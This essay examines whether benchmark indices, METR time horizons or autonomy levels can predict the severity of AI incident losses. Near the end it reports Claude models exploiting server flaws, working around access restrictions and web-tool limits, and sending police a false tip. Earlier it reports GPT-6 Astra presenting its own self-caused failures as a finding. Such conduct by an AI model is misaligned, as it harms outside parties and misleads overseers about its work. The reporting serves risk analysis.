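Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a later estimate by METR, which had more data and close access to Anthropic. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

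When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The second explanation would be a serious problem for a severity model, because the index would underrate Anthropic's models relative to other developers' models. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions.

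### One number or several?

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe how capable a model is. Benchmark scores are correlated strongly enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and the correlation is almost as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). Part of this correlation comes from including models released years apart, which, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, differ on almost any task. A strong correlation over three years therefore doesn't show that different benchmarks rank models from the same month similarly, and comparing models from the same month would help most to separate the effect of capability from the effect of the date.

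Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first component gives positive weight to every benchmark and captures about half of the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that involve acting through software over many steps, but worse at vision and advanced maths. The bottom five models on this component all came from OpenAI and the top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

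The borderline component separates models in a way that probably matters for harm. Claude Sonnet 4 is among the top five on it and o4-mini among the bottom five, although the older table gives them nearly equal ECI values of about 140 and 142. If agents that act through software cause larger losses than systems that only answer questions, these two models differ in a skill that affects severity, yet an ECI-based model would predict nearly the same σ for both.

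The dominance of one component could reflect a single underlying ability that improves performance at everything, or many unrelated abilities that rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for unrelated abilities. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of severity. If there is one underlying ability, a model with a higher ECI should be more able to do harm, even on tasks that no benchmark covers. If there are many, a developer could raise its model's ECI by training it on maths without making it better at hacking, and b would change whenever developers changed their priorities.

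A combined index can understate a model's gain in a specific skill. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an internal-only research model at Anthropic that was just 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month of progress, but far ahead on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give it a wide range of general skills.

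Statistical models with several abilities predict scores better than those with one. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 AI models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then used answers to a few questions to predict scores on 112 tasks the AI model hadn't taken. A version of item response theory with several abilities had an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. It did better than a version with one ability, but still included a general ability that affects every question, with the others added to it. The study's main analysis left out reasoning models, which now make up most of the frontier.

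The gain may not carry over to a severity model, because each extra ability needs its own b, estimated from the same number of severe incidents. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.73 across incidents, the standard error of each b is almost 1.5 times what it would be if they were unrelated, which loses about as much precision as leaving out half the incidents. Gaps in the scores add to the problem, because different sets of abilities can fit sparse data about equally well, and b would mean something different for each set. One number seems the better starting point. If a second is added, the first candidate is a measure of agentic skill (the ability to carry out multi-step tasks with tools).

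### From high scores to large losses

A benchmark score counts all failures equally. An AI purchasing agent fails the task whether it stops to ask for help or orders $6 million of stock twice. A severity model has to distinguish between these failures, but neither the ECI nor the benchmarks behind it record the difference.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Of two agents that score 90%, one may fail the same tenth of tasks every time, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, while the other may fail a tenth of its tasks at random. If a job has 20 steps and the second agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without an error only about 12% of the time. Experiments cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggest that reliability may improve more slowly than capability.

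Epoch AI tested the gap between benchmark scores and dependable work in autumn 2026 by giving six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A human's work at that level would have been sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. People may take a long time to notice a plausible error like this. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that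 none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

The results show that even the models at the top of the ECI are not yet good enough for this employer to stop checking their work. They don't show that the ECI ranks models wrongly, since the models that did best in the trial were also at or near the top of the index. The trial covered only eleven tasks at one research organisation, and none of the failures did much harm.

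That level may matter more for severity than any ten-point gain below it. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and has since partly automated that step. A bad chart wastes a few minutes if an employee checks every one, but it can reach readers once nobody does. If companies hand over tasks in this way, σ for a given task would stay low for years and then jump, even though the ECI had been rising steadily. The jumps would come at different times for different tasks, which might smooth the average, but a straight line in log σ would then be only a convenient approximation.

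A test closer to the work people delegate to AI might track these jumps better. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a standard a paying client would accept. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. As a covariate, though, the index would have the problems of a single benchmark, since nearly all older models would score close to zero and no model could score above 100%.

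A reliability score would be more useful for predicting how often incidents happen than how bad they are. Higher reliability could even make incidents more severe, since people check reliable systems less and trust them with more money. An analyst would also need to measure reliability the same way for models going back several years, by running each task many times. Old models may no longer be available to test.

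### Indices for particular kinds of harm

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A maths score of 160 means a model does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Models can rank differently on different versions. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. For an insurer covering coding agents, the software score has the stronger causal link to harm, and using it instead of the overall score reverses the prediction of which model should cause larger losses.

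The cyber version is the most promising for misuse, the largest category of incidents in the MIT tracker. It draws on many cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out. It can also show which tools attackers could plausibly have. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models score about the same on it as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A criminal who wants to avoid a developer's monitoring would probably choose an open-weight model. At 13 points a year, that lag equals about seven points. If b is 0.042, using the closed frontier as x would then overstate σ by about a third. The open-weight frontier would be a better x for attacks that use open-weight models.

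Narrower indices use fewer scores, so a single odd result can change a model's index value a lot. Epoch AI asks for only two benchmarks in a field with results between 5% and 95%. Narrower indices also split the incidents by type of harm, which leaves fewer for each estimate. If 10 of 50 exceedances are cyberattacks, estimating b from those 10 alone would more than double its standard error. Sharing one ξ across types of harm would help, as it did for rainfall stations, but each type would still need its own b.

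None of the three versions measures how convincing a cloned voice or fake video is, so they miss much of the recorded misuse. Biology tests measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an ability with an obvious link to mass harm. But b is estimated from past losses, and the records contain no series of AI-assisted biological attacks. An insurer could still include a biology index, but would have to set b by expert judgement.

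## How well do task time horizons serve as the index?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI agent should complete about half the time. Hours of work are easier to picture than a rise in ECI from 150 to 160. They also fit one of the main reasons for expecting a positive b, which is that people give better systems larger jobs.

### From test results to a horizon

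METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. Measuring a model's horizon takes four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
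2. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, then runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a fitted difficulty.

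Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. The tasks are also 16 times as long, so β is 1 and the odds are inversely proportional to task length. The odds therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 when tasks are four times as long, at two hours. The agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its 50% horizon is two hours.

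In the real fit, METR uses about 230 tasks from roughly 80 families of similar tasks and gives less weight to each task in a large family. It chooses h and β separately for each model to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible.

This procedure compares developers more fairly than a collection of published scores does. METR runs every test itself and keeps about 85% of the tasks private, so a developer can't publish only its good results and would struggle to train a model on the answers. However, METR chooses the supporting software separately for each model, so the horizon may overstate what a customer's own setup can do, as a benchmark score at the best setting may.

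### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task set, which gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period after 2023. In November 2026, it published another update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

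The doubling time seems to have shortened gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

These differences matter a great deal over a few years. The table below assumes that σ starts at $1 million and grows in proportion to the frontier horizon raised to the power 0.3, and that ξ stays at 0.5.

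| Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year | σ after three years | Chance of an excess above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | $2.9 million | 14% |
| 4.3 months | 6.9× | $5.7 million | 28% |
| 3.6 months | 10× | $8 million | 38% |

An insurer who relied on the 2025 paper's trend would thus expect well under half as many losses of this size as one who used the November 2026 trend, even if both knew b exactly. METR staff have also underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. By November the longest horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week.

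Extrapolating the trend soon gives horizons so long that the measure becomes doubtful. Three more years of doubling every 3.6 months would raise a 40-hour horizon to about 41,000 hours, or some 20 years of one person's work. METR counts a job as one long task only if it does not easily split into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Companies divide almost any 20-year job among many people, so it is unclear which tasks could test such a horizon.

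### Errors at the top of the scale

Time horizons are least certain for the most capable models. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. Claude Mythos Preview had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

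With b at 0.3, the interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a 2.1-fold range in σ. Random errors this large lower the fitted b more when the true horizons vary less across the incidents. If the base-10 logarithm of the true horizons has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier compute example, the fitted b falls only from 0.30 to about 0.28, whereas "Speculative" compute figures lowered it to 0.16. But if the incidents all involve recent leading models, and about two-thirds of the horizons lie within a factor of two of the median, the fitted b also falls to about 0.16. An analyst therefore needs incidents from weak systems as well as strong ones.

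In a research note from March 2026, METR found that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in time horizon estimates. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Several of the longer public tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well on.

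Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model can get a shorter horizon by performing better. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and better fit the results on longer tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

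METR also found a mistake in its model. A penalty on steep slopes in the fitting procedure had made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' horizons too short. METR corrected this in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With b at 0.3, that lowers the σ that an already fitted severity model predicts for these systems by at most about 6%. The correction also narrows the gap between strong and weak models' horizons, so refitting the severity model with the new values would give a slightly higher b.

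Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely than others to have times that are too high. METR's rough correction for this noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

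*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That result matters more for a severity model, because b depends on the ratios between horizons rather than their lengths in hours.

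Those ratios could still be biased, because stronger experts may have done the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. If so, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than the people who did the short tasks would have needed. The gap between weak and strong models would then look too small, and the fitted b would be too high.

### Missing models and the new task set

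An analyst also needs a time horizon for the model that failed, and METR has not measured every important model. Its page for the 1.1 task set lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, so its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

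METR can also judge a new model without relying on its time horizon. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic.

An analyst could fill the gaps by converting ECI values into hours. But, like compute figures estimated from benchmarks, the converted values couldn't help show which index explains severity better.

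The November 2026 update fixes the most obvious fault, the shortage of long tasks. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the 1.1 set as nearly saturated. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The suite therefore now covers a horizon of about a week.

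Longer tasks don't solve the problem of measuring how long humans take, though, and may make it worse. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. Longer tasks also don't provide time horizons for the models METR skips. METR had corrected a separate problem, the mistake in the fitting procedure, eight months earlier.

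Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An analyst who switched from horizons to METR's separate capability index, the MCI, would have to estimate b again. A severity model also should not mix horizons from different task sets, such as METR's 1.0 and 1.1 results, because a change of tasks could look like a change in capability. METR keeps the two sets of results apart.

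### When tenfold steps are unequal

If x is the logarithm of the horizon, the equation log σ = a + b·x implies that every tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies σ by the same factor, whether the increase is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that these two increases in the horizon represent very different increases in ability.

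METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, replacing the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They combined it with item response theory, the method behind the ECI. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one, and difficulty rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Their estimates were also better than the standard ones at predicting results held back from the fit.

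The best models passed through the flat stretch during the early years of widely used chatbots. A frontier horizon of five hours in late 2025 and a doubling time of 4.3 months imply horizons of about two minutes in spring 2023 and 30 minutes in autumn 2024. An analyst estimating b would draw many of the older incidents from that period.

Suppose that σ really depends on ability, and that the gain in ability from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is a fifth as large as the gain from 30 minutes to five hours. Suppose also that σ is $1 million at 30 minutes and $2 million at five hours, and doubles with each further tenfold increase in time horizon.

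| Horizon | True σ | σ from a line through the first three points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $0.87 million | $0.79 million |
| 30 minutes | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| 5 hours | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| 50 hours | $4 million | $2.8 million |

The line fits the first three points fairly well, and nobody would notice the errors in real loss data. But the fitted b is 0.18, while the exponent for horizons above 30 minutes is 0.30, so the forecast for a 50-hour system is about 30% too low. The underestimate grows as incidents from 2023 and 2024 make up more of the data.

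An analyst could fit b only to systems with horizons above 30 minutes, but this would exclude many of the older incidents. The analyst could instead use the spline's difficulty scale as x. Equal steps would then represent equal gains in ability under the model, but the index would lose its natural unit and become much like the ECI. The spline also provides little information about tasks longer than those in the data, and an insurer's forecasts will soon fall in that range.

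In *General capability*, the essay that compared the ECI to IQ, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. But a severity model needs only a scale on which equal steps multiply σ by equal factors. Horizons might have that property even if they measure ability unevenly, provided that losses depend on the length of the jobs people give to agents. I would not count on this for horizons below 30 minutes, because an owner who tried agents with 3-minute and 30-minute horizons would find them about equally able and probably trust them with similar work.

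The flat stretch also affects how fast progress appears. Within it, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon, and the frontier was mostly there in 2024. In 2025 the frontier was above the flat stretch, but horizons still doubled faster than in 2024. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, ability accelerated more between those years than the doubling times suggest.

### Longer tasks and larger losses

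The causal argument for using horizons is that an agent capable of longer tasks can do more work before a person checks it. An agent that can handle only ten-minute tasks returns to its owner every few steps, so a person has many chances to catch a mistake. With a week-long task, the agent may make an error on the first morning and base the rest of its work on it. For example, a purchasing agent that drafts single orders might waste one order, while one that plans a season's stock could misjudge demand for every product.

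However, the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how much depends on it. Deleting a company's database takes seconds and can do serious harm, while proving a difficult theorem might take a mathematician a week, and a wrong proof does little harm. A short task can also do a lot of harm if it is repeated many times. The faulty chatbot in the earlier example could cause its $6 million in harm by repeating a task that takes a person two minutes.

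The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent acts alone. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. How long an agent runs unattended depends on how much autonomy its owner allows.

The failure rate in use also depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. With β at 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should fail about 6% of one-hour tasks. If its successor has a 40-hour horizon and its owner still gives it one-hour tasks, failures drop to 2.4%, and there is no obvious reason for each one to be more severe. If the owner instead lengthens the tasks in proportion to the horizon, the failure rate stays the same but each failure affects a larger job. The longer horizon raises severity only in the second case, so b partly measures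 how quickly people hand over longer work, and it could change if they became more cautious.

Failures are unevenly spread even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks with mixed results are probably the most dangerous, since a few early successes may persuade the owner to stop checking.

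Switching from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would probably add little information, although a higher success rate might seem closer to what businesses require. The 80% horizon can be much shorter. Opus 4.6's was about an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. But when METR tested its alternative curves on tasks left out of the fit, the version that gave every model the same slope β predicted best. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so using one instead of the other changes only a. METR has not reported horizons at 99%, which would need many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on any faulty ones.

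A larger doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks reflect how well models do the work in which losses occur. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a company. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

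*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's reconstruction of the frontier for 1 September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps fall to 33 and 41 times when both horizons are for the same models. The longer horizons were converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, so at least part of the gap is real.

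A constant ratio between real and measured horizons would not harm a severity model. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of measured ones, *a* would account for the difference. Encouragingly, METR found in follow-up work that other fields show similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. An analyst could then give each field its own *a* and use one *b* for all.

Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap between measured and real-work horizons is growing. Suppose σ depends on the real-work horizon with an exponent of 0.3, and measured horizons grow tenfold while real ones grow threefold. σ then rises by 39%, and an analyst using the measured horizon at the frontier would estimate b as 0.14. If developers later learned to train models for messy work and the two horizons began to grow at the same rate, the next tenfold increase would double σ, but the analyst would forecast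 another 39% rise.

The gap could plausibly grow, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and METR's suite consists largely of similar work. Time horizons should therefore be a better index for incidents involving coding agents and some cyberattacks than for those involving customer service or medical advice. There may be no comparable series for those other uses for some time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

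## Can an AI system's autonomy be measured well enough to serve as the index?

An autonomy index should measure how much people actually let an agent act on its own, whereas a time horizon measures the work it could do if they let it. Actual autonomy is closer to the cause of many losses. For example, a purchasing agent that needs a manager's approval for every order can't waste $6 million overnight, however capable it is.

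### Ability, permission and practice

"Autonomy" can mean what a system could do alone, what its owner permits it to do, or what it does unsupervised in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has figures that show how much these can differ. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve each action, so a model running in it has almost no permission to act alone until the user changes the settings. In practice, the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, lasts about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes.

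The five hours are human working time, so we can't compare them directly with the 42 minutes. Still, Opus 4.5 would score high on ability, close to zero on default permission, and somewhere in between on practice. Benchmark scores and time horizons already cover ability, so a separate autonomy index is worth having only if it measures permission or practice.

Permission also includes the tools an agent can use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat tools separately and define autonomy only by how little the design involves the user. One of their examples is an agent that runs calculations all day without supervision but has no web access. It is highly autonomous by their definition, but it would struggle to cause a large loss directly. A severity model therefore needs to include both what the agent can reach and who checks it.

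### Scales for cars, agents and code

The best-known autonomy scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels:

- **Levels 0 to 2:** a person drives or constantly supervises, even if the car can steer and brake.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car needs no one to take over, as long as it stays within set conditions, such as one city.
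- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

These levels leave out the car's speed, which strongly affects how bad a crash is. A level 4 shuttle moving at walking pace will usually do less damage than a level 2 car on a motorway. The levels also describe what the person is supposed to do rather than what they actually do. In both fatal crashes in Abraham and colleagues' data, the person at the wheel should have been watching the road.

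Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, named after the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Level | User's role | How the agent buys stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the order and asks the agent for help, such as comparing prices |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the manager can take over at any time |
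| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the buying, but asks for the manager's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an order needs the manager's consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the manager can only read the logs or switch it off |

Other scales use similar words and numbers with different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists Feng and colleagues' scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. At level 2 of the earlier scale, the AI is a consultant that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has a different set of five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. An analyst can't combine "level 3" labels from different sources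 without rating the systems again.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise, testers give it increasing help until it does, and the help it needed determines its level. This test mixes ability with permission, because a weak agent would need a lot of help and get a low level even if its owner lets it run all night unsupervised. That would be a bad mistake in a severity model, since a weak agent that nobody watches may be one of the more dangerous systems in the data.

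Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent by reading its code instead. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, use a few set tools, or run any code it writes.
- **Environment:** how far the agent can reach the internet and the computer it runs on.
- **Orchestration:** whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps, limited it, or left it open-ended.
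- **Human in the loop:** whether the agent always asks a person, asks only about when to stop, or never asks.
- **Observability:** whether users get a clear display of what the agent is doing, only logs, or nothing.

These attributes come closer to what a severity model needs because they cover both what an agent can reach and who checks it. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven never consulted the user while running.

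The raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for the human in the loop but 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the framework's own code. The low agreement on actions is a problem because what the agent can do probably matters most for severity.

As a simplification, suppose that raters sort systems into two equally common groups, high and low, and that all raters make random errors at the same rate. A kappa of 0.64 then means that each rater gets about 10% of systems wrong, while 0.30 means about 23%. If σ is really twice as large in the high group, an analyst using one rater's labels would find it about 1.7 times as large with a kappa of 0.64, and about 1.5 times with 0.30. With 0.30, the analyst would underestimate b by nearly half, about as much as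 with "speculative" compute estimates. Averaging several raters' labels would reduce the underestimate.

Even perfect agreement about an agent's code wouldn't tell us how much supervision the agent gets, because the code can't show whether anyone answers its requests for input. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set an agent to ask for human input after every step, but also give it an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay if nobody answers.

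### Putting levels into a regression

Autonomy levels have an order but no defined distance between them, so there is little reason to expect each step up to multiply σ by the same factor, as a straight-line fit requires. Feng and colleagues argue that if a level 4 agent can do something harmful after one simple approval, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. The step from level 3 to level 4 could matter far more than the step from 4 to 5, because the user stops giving regular feedback at level 4.

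Suppose σ is $1 million at levels 1 to 3 and $4 million at levels 4 and 5. An analyst has 100 exceedances, with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 at levels 1 to 5 respectively. A straight line fitted to these would put σ at about $1.7 million for level 3 and $2.3 million for level 4. An insurer that set premiums from this line would overcharge for agents at level 3 and badly undercharge for those at level 4.

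The alternative is a separate coefficient for each level above the lowest:

log σ = a + b₂L₂ + b₃L₃ + b₄L₄ + b₅L₅

Here L₄ is 1 for a system at level 4 and 0 for any other, and the other indicators are defined the same way. With only five exceedances at level 5 and a shared ξ of 0.5, the 95% interval for the ratio of σ at level 5 to σ at level 1 would run from the estimate divided by about 3.7 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.7. If the estimated ratio were 4, the interval would run from about 1.1, which is almost no difference, to about 15.

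Merging levels is a reasonable compromise. With levels 1 to 3 in one group and levels 4 and 5 in the other, the fourfold difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, and the analyst would almost certainly detect it. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the losses, because an analyst who tried every possible division would find some difference by chance.

### What people let coding agents do

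Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of autonomy in use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median barely moved. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, so greater ability can't be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

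People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. An index based only on the approval setting would count this change as a loss of supervision.

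Running time is also a flawed measure of autonomy because it depends on the AI model's speed. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes. If x were the logarithm of turn length and b were 0.3, the severity model would predict a σ 24% lower for the same work.

Anthropic also looked at almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 73% as having a person involved in some way, 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% as irreversible. Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The share of irreversible actions may be the most useful of these figures for modelling severity, since a person can often limit the damage from an error that can be undone.

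Comparing developers is much harder. Anthropic's figures cover only its own models, and the company can't reliably link customers' separate requests into sessions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is an outside study that uses activity records from Claude Code and defines a turn as everything between two human inputs. In principle, companies could collect similar records for other agents. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of OpenAI's Codex, such as sandboxing, scheduled automations and automatic review, some of which have counterparts in Claude Code. An analyst can learn from a list of features what users can permit, but not how often they permit it. Even with usage figures, an analyst couldn't treat automatic approval inside a sandbox as equivalent to automatic approval on a company's live systems.

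### Access to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases that help to test whether autonomy causes harm. Claude models ran commands on other organisations' servers by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

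In one test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous autumn, was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic said the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers.

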